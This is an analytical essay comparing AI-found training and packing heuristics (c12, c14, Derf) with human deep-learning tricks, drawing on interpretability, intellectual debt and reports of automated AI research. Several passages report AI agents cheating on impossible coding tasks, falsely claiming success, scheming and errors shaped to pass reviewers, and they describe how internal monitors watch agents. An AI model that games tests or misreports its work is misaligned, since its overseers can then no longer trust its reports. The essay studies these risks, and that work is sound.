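Herrmann and Pallez (2025, revised June 2026) examined the packing rules more closely in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They use the name c12 for the best rule for the standard test sets, where bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely.

c12 scores a bin by the gap that would remain after adding the item. Gaps of up to 7 score between 1 and 4, with higher scores for tighter fits. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and all larger gaps score 0.99. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when three bins are available:

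| Free space | Gap after adding the item | c12's score |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 85 | 25 | 0.99 |
| 150 (empty bin) | 90 | 0.99 |

Best-fit would use the first bin and leave a gap of 15, which would stay empty because no item is smaller than 20. Under c12, the other two bins tie for the highest score, and the program picks the earlier one, leaving a gap of 25. About one item in 14 is small enough to fit that gap. The first bin also keeps its 75 units free for later items.

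An empty bin is always available and always leaves a gap above 21, so c12 never places an item where it would leave a gap from 8 to 21. Five of its ten thresholds therefore have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez replaced the whole list with a short rule that uses best-fit if the gap would be less than 7, and otherwise uses first-fit among bins where the gap would be more than 21. Their rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of their tests and never differed by more than one.

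A reader can get that description from the code, but not the reason behind it, because the smallest item size is not in the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several of their rules accept only very tight fits and avoid small gaps that are unlikely to be filled. Herrmann and Pallez added that this should help only if there are few small items and many items in total, so that later ones can use the space held open. They checked the second condition by varying the number of items. With 500 items, c12 used 2% fewer bins than best-fit on average, but with fewer than 90 it did worse.

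### Three lines that do not reveal a strategy

The best rule for Weibull data, c14, is much shorter than c12 and much harder to understand. Here bins hold 100 units. Write s for the size of the item, b for a bin's free space and c for the largest free space in any bin, which is 100 as long as one bin is empty. c14 then does three things:

1. It gives each bin the score (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
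2. It reverses the sign of the score unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
3. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

The first two steps are odd but understandable. The score in step 1 is usually lowest for an empty bin, so after the sign change an empty bin usually scores highest. Up to this point, the rule fills a bin exactly if it can and otherwise opens a new one, which would be a very poor way to pack.

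Step 3 changes that, and it makes the choice depend on the order in which the bins happen to be listed. Take an item of size 50, one bin with 55 units free, one with 80, and an empty one:

| Free space, in list order | Scores after step 2 | Scores after step 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 80, 100 | −41.7, −10.6, −4.1 | −41.7, 31.1, 6.5 | The bin with 80 free |
| 80, 55, 100 | −10.6, −41.7, −4.1 | −10.6, −31.1, 37.7 | The empty bin |

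The bins and the item are the same in both rows. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it's hard to see what packing strategy it produces over thousands of items, or why that strategy should be good. Herrmann and Pallez say they could no longer interpret the rule from its code at this step.

They turned to experiments instead. A plot of the score suggested that c14 prefers bins that are nearly empty or that come after a fairly full one, so they compared its decisions on 50,000 items with those of worst-fit, which uses the bin with the most free space. When neither rule opened a new bin, they mostly chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst-fit would have used an old one. In those cases, the gap that worst-fit would have left was usually below about 20.

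They therefore summarize c14 as a rule that fills a bin exactly if possible, otherwise uses worst-fit if the gap would be more than 20, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 doesn't appear in the code. They also say the summary differs noticeably from what c14 does. In the second row of the table, for example, the summarized rule would choose the bin with 80 free, leaving a gap of 30, but c14 opens a new bin. They had tried other experiments first and published only the ones that worked. They think they would have had to experiment in the same way to understand a complete black box.

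A description in words doesn't necessarily help either. A later system, Evolution of Heuristics, has the language model develop a plain-language idea along with each program. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) reports that the system's best packing rule combines a weighted average of how full the bin is, a "dynamic adjustment" and an exponentially decaying factor. This description names the parts of the formula but doesn't explain why they should pack bins well. Herrmann and Pallez found this rule less opaque than c14, because each bin's score depends only on that bin and the item, but still largely hard to explain.

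### A simpler rule with two settings

Once they had worked out what the rules were doing, Herrmann and Pallez wrote their own version with two settings, a and b:

- If some bin would be left with a gap of at most a, use the tightest fit.
- Otherwise, use a standard rule such as first-fit or worst-fit among the bins that would be left with a gap of at least about b.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

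For the data behind c12, the best settings were a = 5 and b = 24 with first-fit. These settings beat c12 by 0.71% on average and best-fit by 2.71%. For the Weibull data, a = 1 and b = 21 with worst-fit beat c14 by 0.12% and best-fit by 3.39%. All the experiments, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop.

The gains over c12 and c14 are small. The human rule's main advantage is that people can adapt it. An engineer who has to pack different items knows which two numbers to change and can tell when the rule will go wrong. If every item is much smaller than b, the rule leaves about b units free in each bin and, in the worst case, needs c/(c − b) times as many bins as the optimum. With c = 100 and b = 21, that's 27% more bins than necessary.

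Herrmann and Pallez tested this on several other distributions, where their rule did better than both the standard rules and the machine-found ones. The comparison somewhat favours their rule, because they retuned a and b for each distribution but left c12 and c14 unchanged. They accept that their rule would be just as specialized if its settings were fixed.

Sim and colleagues ran the machine-found rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections without retuning. Plain best-fit did best overall and c12 came second. c14 used the most bins of any rule in every collection, even one whose item sizes also followed a Weibull distribution. A user would have had no warning of this from the excellent scores in the original paper, the formula or its short length.

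Herrmann and Pallez go further and argue that the packing rules don't amount to a mathematical discovery, since nobody seems to have studied these particular distributions before and the problem turned out to be easy. But they admit that it may have helped them to know in advance, from FunSearch, that something better than best-fit existed. This fits how Romera-Paredes and colleagues had hoped people would use FunSearch: it would produce a solution, and researchers would examine it for useful features.

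### What carries over to neural networks

These examples come from outside deep learning. A packing rule has no weights or training, and researchers can replay each of its decisions alongside another rule's and know exactly how the item sizes are distributed. A new layer or optimizer is harder to analyze because it acts through millions of weights over a long training run, on data that nobody can describe with a formula.

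The main difficulty is the same, though. c12 works because of the items it receives, which its code doesn't describe. The formula for SwiGLU shows how to multiply two lists of numbers, but its benefit must depend partly on the network, data and optimizer used with it, so reading the formula more carefully isn't enough to explain why it helps. Finding the explanation should usually be harder than it was for bin packing, because every experiment on a neural network requires training one.

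Herrmann and Pallez similarly distinguish programs that people can read from programs they can interpret. They borrow a definition under which a method is interpretable only if a user can predict its results. They conclude that nobody could have predicted from c14's code that it would beat best-fit. Most human tricks would fail this demanding test too. For example, nobody could have predicted the size of SwiGLU's gain from its formula in 2020.

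### A search for a better curve

A neural-network example is the function that the team behind *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* found to replace normalization layers. It is called Derf, and it has the same form as Dynamic Tanh with a different curve and one more learned number, s:

y = γ · erf(αx + s) + β

The error function, erf, comes from statistics, where it gives the area under part of a bell curve. It rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, much like tanh. At 0.5, 1 and 2, erf is 0.52, 0.84 and 0.995, while tanh is 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96.

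People directed this search far more than they did with FunSearch. The team first chose four properties that seemed important and tested each on an image Transformer by deforming known functions:

- **Centred on zero.** Adding 1 to the output of erf lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 81.6%, and adding 2 made training fail.
- **Bounded.** The straight line y = x failed, but the same line cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.2%.
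- **Sensitive near zero.** Making tanh flat between −2 and 2 lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 81.1%.
- **Always rising or always falling.** A sine wave reached 81.6%, whereas erf turned upside down reached 82.5%, almost the same as the original.

The researchers then clipped, shifted and mirrored familiar functions to meet all four conditions, and trained networks with 16 of the resulting functions. They picked erf because it scored best on an image classifier and two image generators. Computers trained and scored the networks, but people set the limits of the search and supplied the candidates, so Derf is a borderline case of an AI-found design. The method is closer to Shazeer's trials of gated layers than to drawing a million samples from a language model.

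The image classifier reached 82.8% accuracy with Derf, 82.3% with layer normalization, and 82.6% with tanh and the same extra number s. Derf also did better than layer normalization on larger image models, speech and DNA sequences. On GPT-2, the only language model tested, it tied with layer normalization at a loss of 2.94, after the team tried several starting values for α.

The team looked for a reason after finding the function. With all random distortions switched off, networks with Derf had a slightly higher loss on the training data than normalized ones in all ten models, even where they did better on new data. The researchers hypothesize that Derf acts as a mild regularizer. Normalization adjusts to the activations it receives, while Derf applies one fixed curve to everything, which would leave the network less freedom to overfit. One test would be to train both kinds of network on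 increasing amounts of data and see whether Derf's advantage shrinks as overfitting becomes less of a problem.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't explain why erf beats tanh, which is also a fixed curve. The team's measurements show that Derf fits the training data better than Dynamic Tanh, but not why. The team also rescaled tanh to match erf as closely as possible, replacing tanh(x) with tanh(1.205x). The two curves then never differ by more than about 0.02, yet erf still did slightly better in all four image models. Since the network learns α anyway, the rescaling gave it no new functions and only changed where training started. Either a tiny difference in shape matters, or some of the gap is noise.

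The four property tests are more informative than the winning formula. An engineer can use them to predict that a curve with a wide flat middle will probably do badly, much as the two conditions for c12 show when holding space open will help. Researchers learned both by changing something and observing the result.

van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, want to build such experiments into automated design itself. They complain that systems based on language models rarely show why a generated algorithm works or which of its parts matter. They propose benchmarks that trace performance to individual components and settings, along with measurements of the problems on which an algorithm does well, and they would feed both back into the search.

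c14 shows why the measurements of the problems are needed as well. An ablation would reveal that its third step is essential, because without it the rule opens a new bin for nearly every item. But the ablation would not reveal that the step holds space open for later items, or that this only helps when there are many items and few small ones. Shazeer's ablations of gated layers had the same limit, since they located the gain without explaining it. A formula of one line can therefore be as unexplained as a long program, whether a person or a machine found it.

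## Do AI-found designs differ in kind or in degree?

A person found SwiGLU and an automated search found c14, but readers can't tell from either formula why the method works. An unexplained formula therefore isn't enough to show that AI-found designs differ in kind from human ones. Almost any two things can be described as different in kind, so the test should be based on what people can do about a design they don't understand.

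Three remedies have worked for unexplained human tricks: running later experiments, as Santurkar and colleagues did with batch normalization; working out later theories, as several teams did for residual scaling; and asking the designers, as Narang, Fedus and colleagues did during their 2021 retest of Transformer changes. A difference between AI-found and human-found designs is one of kind if it stops one of these remedies from working, and one of degree if the remedies still work but take longer, cost more or fail more often. By this test, a design with a very strange origin differs only in degree if researchers can still find out what it does with an ordinary ablation.

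### The case for degree

People also find designs by trial and error. Szegedy and colleagues recommended a scaling factor between 0.1 and 0.3 without saying why, and Shazeer attributed the success of his gated layers to divine benevolence. Other inventors gave reasons that were false, such as internal covariate shift. AI agents have mostly recombined methods that people had already used.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI progress in much the same way. Ideas as big as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says its model Claude now excels at this kind of work. The company has an interest in making that claim, but its description of human practice fits the history of warmup and residual scaling well. An agent that works this way continues the practice that produced those tricks.

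People are also still involved in most automated research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So for many current designs, somebody chose the problem, corrected the agent and accepted the result. That person can explain the goal and the tests, though perhaps not the purpose of every part.

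All this describes the typical design of 2026. A difference in kind could still exist in unusual cases, or appear as the systems improve.

### An argument about alignment research

The most developed case for such differences comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under the plan, each generation of agents helps to make the next one safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

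Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable system directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.
2. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge what the results imply.
3. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so agents that learn from it will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
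4. In most sciences later work corrects such errors, but here a mistaken estimate could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

For the third step, Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physicists could correct the mistake because hypotheses in physics are easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues think correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

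The argument does not carry over directly to most deep learning tricks. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment with capabilities research, where researchers can usually measure what they want, change the training and measure again. Designing an optimizer to lower the loss is capabilities research, whereas designing a training recipe to make a model honest is alignment research, and the agents studied by Chen and colleagues were designing recipes of that sort. So how strongly the argument applies depends on what a design is for, as well as on who found it.

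The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a loss is also a proxy, and Han and colleagues found that it can mislead people choosing the weight decay. But in that case researchers could check by running the next phase of training.

### No designer who holds a reason

Engineers can ask Shazeer why he tried a gate, but they can't ask anyone why c14 was tried. FunSearch took about a million samples from a language model and kept c14 because it packed well. Whether this difference matters depends on what people have learned by asking human designers.

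Human designers have been fairly good sources on what they did but poor ones on why it helped. The inventors who replied to Narang and colleagues confirmed that the team had implemented their techniques correctly, which helped to rule out implementation errors as the reason for the failed retests. Ioffe and Szegedy gave a reason why batch normalization worked, but it failed when tested, and Vaswani and colleagues gave no reason for warmup.

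An agent's log can show what the agent did, often in more detail than a person would remember. Agents can also state reasons. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents had to write up each method before testing it, so they couldn't fit the explanation to the result. But the write-up may not reflect what led the model to propose the method, and agents sometimes misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These rates are probably not typical, because ordinary tasks give an agent less reason to cheat, but they are high enough that nobody should take an agent's account on trust.

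The covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization needed testing even though it came from the method's human designers. Santurkar and colleagues tested it by adding noise to a network, and they could have run the same test if an AI agent had proposed it. The lack of a human designer therefore makes AI-found designs different only in degree.

### Errors that people would not make

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that look different from human ones. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py, a name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. They add that models can recognize from subtle clues who wrote a text, so information could also leak in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

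This weakens code review, because reviewers look mainly for the kinds of mistake they know. Few would have known to check for the rounding bug in Rahimi's example or the poorly shuffled text in the original Sophia comparison. Retesting is affected much less, because a second team that reruns a comparison in its own code can find that a gain is missing without knowing what went wrong the first time.

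It can also be useful for agents to have different blind spots from people, since each can then check the other, provided that people can follow up the false alarms. Anthropic ran an automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed those bugs.

Unfamiliar errors would make AI-found designs different in kind if the errors survived retesting too. This could happen if the agent that found the design also wrote the test, and the leak was in the test. A separate team can still prevent this by using its own test.

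### Selection against the reviewer

A more serious problem is that training can teach agents what reviewers accept. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research is optimized for human approval more strongly than human research ever was, and that this concentrates the remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones. Training on their verdicts then removes nine-tenths of an agent's obvious flaws and leaves the subtle ones alone:

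| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| After training | 9 | 10 | about 9 | about 10 |

Review catches 82% of the flaws before training and only 48% afterwards, but the number of missed flaws falls from 18 to about 10, so the research has improved. The outcome would be worse than before only if something else also changed. The agent might learn to produce new subtle flaws, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that errors could become harder and harder to spot. It might also produce ten times as much research, with about 100 missed flaws. Or reviewers who rarely find anything wrong might stop looking carefully.

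How their work is evaluated influences human researchers too. Lucky results and weak baselines make methods look better on benchmarks, and Wen, Hall and colleagues used a fairer comparison to show that the reported speedups of new optimizers were inflated. Better evaluation also exposes this problem in agents' work. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for a single benchmark, tests on other benchmarks showed that the resulting methods had little general effect.

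Later experiment is therefore a remedy only if it uses an evaluator that the search has not already exploited. Researchers can always test an optimizer on another dataset or model size. But some recipes are meant to keep a powerful system safe in situations that nobody dares to create. For those, human judgement of the evidence may be the only evaluator left, and later experiment would then fail because the agent has already learned from that judgement. This is the most plausible difference in kind on the list, though human alignment researchers cannot test their recipes in those situations either, and only the strength of the selection is specific to agents.

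### Designers that share their mistakes

Agents that run on the same model share the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one generation of agents, each giving evidence that the next generation is not scheming. If each paper had an independent one-in-five chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten relied on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory had a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance that all ten were misleading would be at least 10%, about a million times higher.

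Reviewers can easily spot some of these links, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are hidden. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on each other even if no two of them do. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but any two of them determine the third.

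Human researchers also share mistakes. Many optimizer papers copied one learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and papers repeated the covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization for years after it had failed. In both cases, the correction came from a group that did not share the assumption. Such groups become scarcer if agents running the same model propose a design, write the code, review it and run the retest, because even ten thousand copies of one model might provide little more independent judgement than a single copy.

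For now, people can retest a design themselves or have a model from another company do it, although different companies' models learn from overlapping text and may share some errors. Shared errors can affect which comparisons researchers run and how they read the results, but they don't change the loss that a training run produces. The difference between AI-found and human-found designs is still one of degree, but it would become one of kind if nobody independent were left to check the results.

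### Arguments that no human can follow

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that solutions for superintelligent systems may rest on concepts people don't have, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. In that case, people could not find any errors in the argument. This is a forecast about much stronger systems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues called some of their agents' ideas alien but still found all of them understandable.

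People can miss errors even in arguments they are able to follow. Mathematicians could follow the convergence proofs of both Adam and AMSGrad, yet both proofs contained errors, and the error in Adam's went uncorrected for about three years.

People may also be able to check an AI system's claim without following the argument behind it. Suppose a system derives the right learning rate for a network of 10,000 layers from a theory that no person understands. Engineers can train the network at that rate and at several others. If the system finds the right rate for many networks, its designs become predictable in practice, although nobody can explain them. But people could not develop the theory further themselves, or see from its assumptions where it would stop working, as Yang and colleagues could with their depth rule.

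That loss would mean humans could no longer rely on later theory to explain the designs, so AI-found designs would differ in kind even for ordinary training methods. Experiments would still protect users of those methods from much of the harm, but they might not do so in alignment research, where the conclusion may be as hard to check as the argument.

### Intellectual debt and the backlog

A thousand AI-found designs can cause trouble even if each is as easy to explain as a human one, because the unexplained ones accumulate. In *Intellectual Debt*, Harvard law professor Zittrain says that people take on a debt when they use an answer that works without knowing why it works, and that they can clear it later by finding the explanation. He takes the idea from technical debt, the future trouble that programmers create with hasty fixes.

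Zittrain's main example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897, 98 years before an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. Refusing aspirin until then would have been absurd, and Zittrain agrees that it can be worth using something before anyone can explain it. The explanation was still useful, because it gave researchers leads for better painkillers.

A simple calculation shows how the debt grows with the rate of adoption. If engineers adopt r designs a year and each takes T years to explain, the designs still waiting are those adopted in the last T years:

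backlog = r × T

If researchers adopt 10 designs a year and each takes four years to explain, 40 designs are unexplained at any time. If they adopt 1,000 a year, the backlog grows to 4,000. To keep it at 40, they would have to explain each design within about 15 days of adopting it (40/1,000 of a year). These numbers are illustrative, but four years is a reasonable guess because usable explanations of batch normalization, residual scaling and warmup took three to nine years.

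The formula assumes that every design eventually gets an explanation. If a tenth never do, the backlog grows without limit, by one design a year at the slower rate and by 100 a year at the faster one. But engineers also drop old designs. If they replaced each one after six months, only 500 unexplained designs would be in use at the faster rate. Most of those designs would never get an explanation, though, because hardly anyone studies an abandoned trick.

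Zittrain's larger worry is that unexplained answers interact. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and each new one adds combinations to test. Likewise, 40 designs form 780 pairs, and 4,000 form about eight million. Zittrain says the number of necessary tests grows exponentially, which is right if combinations of more than two also matter.

He illustrates the problem with two booksellers on Amazon. Each day, one set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule is simple and sensible alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book costs $1.7 million after 41 days, and a used book about flies did reach that price. Training methods can also interact. For example, weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate in a layer followed by normalization.

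Deep learning has fewer dangerous pairs than the formula suggests, because many designs are alternatives to each other. An engineer normally trains a given weight with one optimizer, so most pairs of optimizers will never be used together. Engineers can also test a whole recipe at once, which shows whether the combination works on the tasks they tested, but not which part will cause problems when they change the model.

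However large the backlog of unexplained designs grows, researchers can still pick one and study it. The difference in volume is therefore one of degree, but if there are too few researchers, it is large enough to leave most designs unexplained for as long as anyone uses them.

### How fast automated research is growing

Nobody has published a count of AI-found designs in use, so r is unknown. The closest evidence comes mostly from AI companies' reports on themselves:

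| Company | Self-reported figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | April–June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday | August 2026 |

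These figures measure activity rather than discoveries. Anthropic says its code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says some of his colleagues disagree.

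"Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warnings that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. OpenAI says its researchers are running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power has also grown.

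In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week outside study of Anthropic, for which it had access to confidential data. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the benchmark capabilities of the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure and reports that most of the help came from AI working as a research assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

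If adoptions had sped up by the same factor, 10 a year would have become 19. With each one staying in the backlog for four years, the backlog would have grown from 40 to 76, far short of 4,000. Agents propose methods much faster than this, but each change to a large model's recipe still has to go through expensive tests and fit in with the rest of the recipe, so the rate of proposals is a poor guide to the rate of adoptions.

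The pace may change. METR, quoted in the Indian Express, sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a safety-policy threshold concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

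### Secrecy

Outside researchers can run later experiments only on designs that a company has disclosed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

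Outsiders can't apply any of the three remedies to a secret design. By the test, secret designs therefore differ in kind from published ones, but this is equally true of a trick that a human engineer found and the company kept secret. Researchers could run the critical tests of batch normalization because Ioffe and Szegedy had published the method, the settings and their reasoning. If most AI-found designs turn out to be secret, people may blame their AI origin for an obstacle that their owners created.

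### Complete logs and cheap labour

Automated research also has two advantages over human research. The first is that it can keep a record of every failed attempt. Human researchers seldom publish theirs, and a reader who sees only the winner can't tell how much of its score was luck. Suppose a useless change has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a certain gain. The chance of seeing at least one such gain is about 0.5% after five attempts, but 83% after 1,773, the number of experiments that ASI-ARCH ran. With a complete log, readers can count the attempts and correct for this. Failed variants also show which parts of a design matter, and Szegedy and colleagues left no such record for residual scaling.

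A complete log is useful only if somebody reads it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic monitors about 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, and the company analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to people. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, and searching logs for the reason a design works would take different tools, but the figures suggest how little of the record people can read themselves.

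The other advantage is that agents can help test and explain designs as well as find them. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% about fifteen months later. That makes routine retesting much easier, although rerunning the inventor's own code would not have exposed the problem with Sophia.

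If agents also made explaining designs 100 times faster, the backlog in the calculation would stay at 40 even with 1,000 adoptions a year. The backlog grows if explanation speeds up less than discovery does, and there is reason to expect that. A search for a better optimizer has a loss to minimize, while judging an explanation is closer to the tasks on which Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is unreliable. An agent that people reward for convincing explanations may produce another account like internal covariate shift.

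One way around this is to reward agents for predictions that others can check, instead of for persuading a reader. For example, De and Smith's account of batch normalization implied which very deep networks would train without it, and anyone could test that. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for large bodies of research. One agent would condense the research into a few new papers, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. The summary would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would have less to read, but a faithful summary of mistaken research would score as well as one of correct research.

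### What would show a difference in kind

Where people can measure a design's benefit, AI-found designs still differ from human-found ones only in degree. Experiments can test a design whoever found it, and nobody has yet reported an AI-found training method whose reasoning humans can't understand. For methods meant to make very capable systems safe, selection against the reviewer and shared mistakes could already be differences in kind, because there may be no measurement that would expose an error. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect this, though they rely mostly on argument rather than experiment.

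Researchers could look for the change directly:

| Difference | What to measure | Result that would suggest a difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| No designer with a reason | Whether agents' stated reasons predict the results of ablations | The reasons predict nothing, and the logs don't help either |
| Unfamiliar errors | How often separate teams find errors that agents made | Retests miss them as often as readers do |
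| Selection against the reviewer | Scores on tests that the search never used | Reviewers' ratings keep rising while these scores stop |
| Shared mistakes | Whether people and unrelated models reach the same verdicts as the original model | Every available checker makes the same errors |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Whether skilled outsiders can learn to predict where a design will fail | They get no better even after many experiments |
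| Volume | Adoptions and explanations per year | The backlog keeps growing although agents help to explain designs |

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would fill in some of these rows. In one, a team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of other agents. In others, agents work on research problems with known answers that are too recent to be in the agents' training data.

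The last row needs data that only companies have. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking this automation, partly to find out whether people's ability to oversee the work is keeping up. It would be easy to add a count of unexplained designs in use, with the date engineers adopted each one.

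Each of these measurements also needs a human comparison. If outsiders fail to explain nine out of ten AI-found designs, but also fail to explain nine out of ten human tricks of the same age, the result doesn't show a difference in kind.

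## What the human record implies for legibility demands

Comparing AI-found designs with human tricks shows how far the two differ, but it doesn't settle how much people should have to know about a design before they use it. The parity argument offers an answer. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Engineers adopted many human-found tricks before anyone had a tested explanation of why they worked.
2. They were right to do so.
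3. AI-found designs do not differ from human-found ones in any way that affects how much people need to know before using them.
4. Designs that do not differ in any such way should face the same demands.
5. Therefore AI-found designs should face no stricter demand than human-found tricks have faced.

### The unwritten standard for human tricks

Engineers did adopt tricks they couldn't explain, but those tricks still had to work for other teams, even though nobody wrote that requirement down. By the time SwiGLU became a default, many teams had trained models with it, and any of them could have gone back to the old layer if it had done worse. A design that an agent found last week has passed only the tests in that agent's own search. Taken literally, parity between AI-found and human-found designs would require outsiders to retest the agent's design before it becomes a default, so parity is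 a stricter standard than it sounds.

The claim that engineers were right is easier to dispute. The same history could be read as a bad habit that did little harm, because a poor choice usually did no more than waste some computing time or make a model slightly worse. People also judge the habit too favourably if they remember batch normalization and SwiGLU, which worked, and forget the many Transformer changes that failed when Narang, Fedus and colleagues retested them. A neighbouring field seems to have done worse. Van Stein and colleagues write that researchers have proposed a huge number of nature-inspired optimization methods, often without comparing them with the best existing ones, and that many can't even compete with random search.

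These cases, though, went wrong for lack of fair tests. Using well-tested methods that nobody can explain has done much less visible damage. The human record therefore gives some support for using unexplained methods, but only when they have been tested fairly.

Whether AI-found designs differ from human ones in a relevant way depends mainly on whether experiments can measure their benefit. If they don't differ, both kinds should face the same demand for explanation, and people could achieve that either by accepting unexplained AI designs or by asking for more explanation of human designs too.

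### Double standards for people and machines

Philosophers have had a similar argument about machines that make decisions. In 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody holds people to this standard. A human credit checker may favour a well-groomed applicant over an unshaven one, then give an acceptable reason for the decision without knowing what really caused it. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think machines should only have to give the kind of reasons people give each other. Requiring an account of their inner workings could keep accurate systems out of medicine and law,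 where they might do the most good.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them. He disputes only the second. He argues that human decision-making is opaque, but in a way that is stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe. For example, people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI system might develop new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. His standard doesn't favour humans as such. If new kinds of people appeared who were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, and perhaps as indifferent to human concerns, he thinks nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

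Other philosophers defend a double standard on practical grounds. People can inspect and change a program in ways they can't with a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the program does. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic system pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle. The useful explanation was that the designers had let the system rely so heavily on a single sensor, although it would also be true in a sense that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply.

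These arguments all concern decisions, usually about particular people, and only some carry over to design methods. A rejected loan applicant may be owed a reason and a chance to appeal, but this doesn't apply to an optimizer, which makes no decisions about people. A decision-making system also applies its hidden process to every new case, whereas a published method stays the same. SwiGLU, for example, multiplies the same two lists of numbers regardless of who proposed it.

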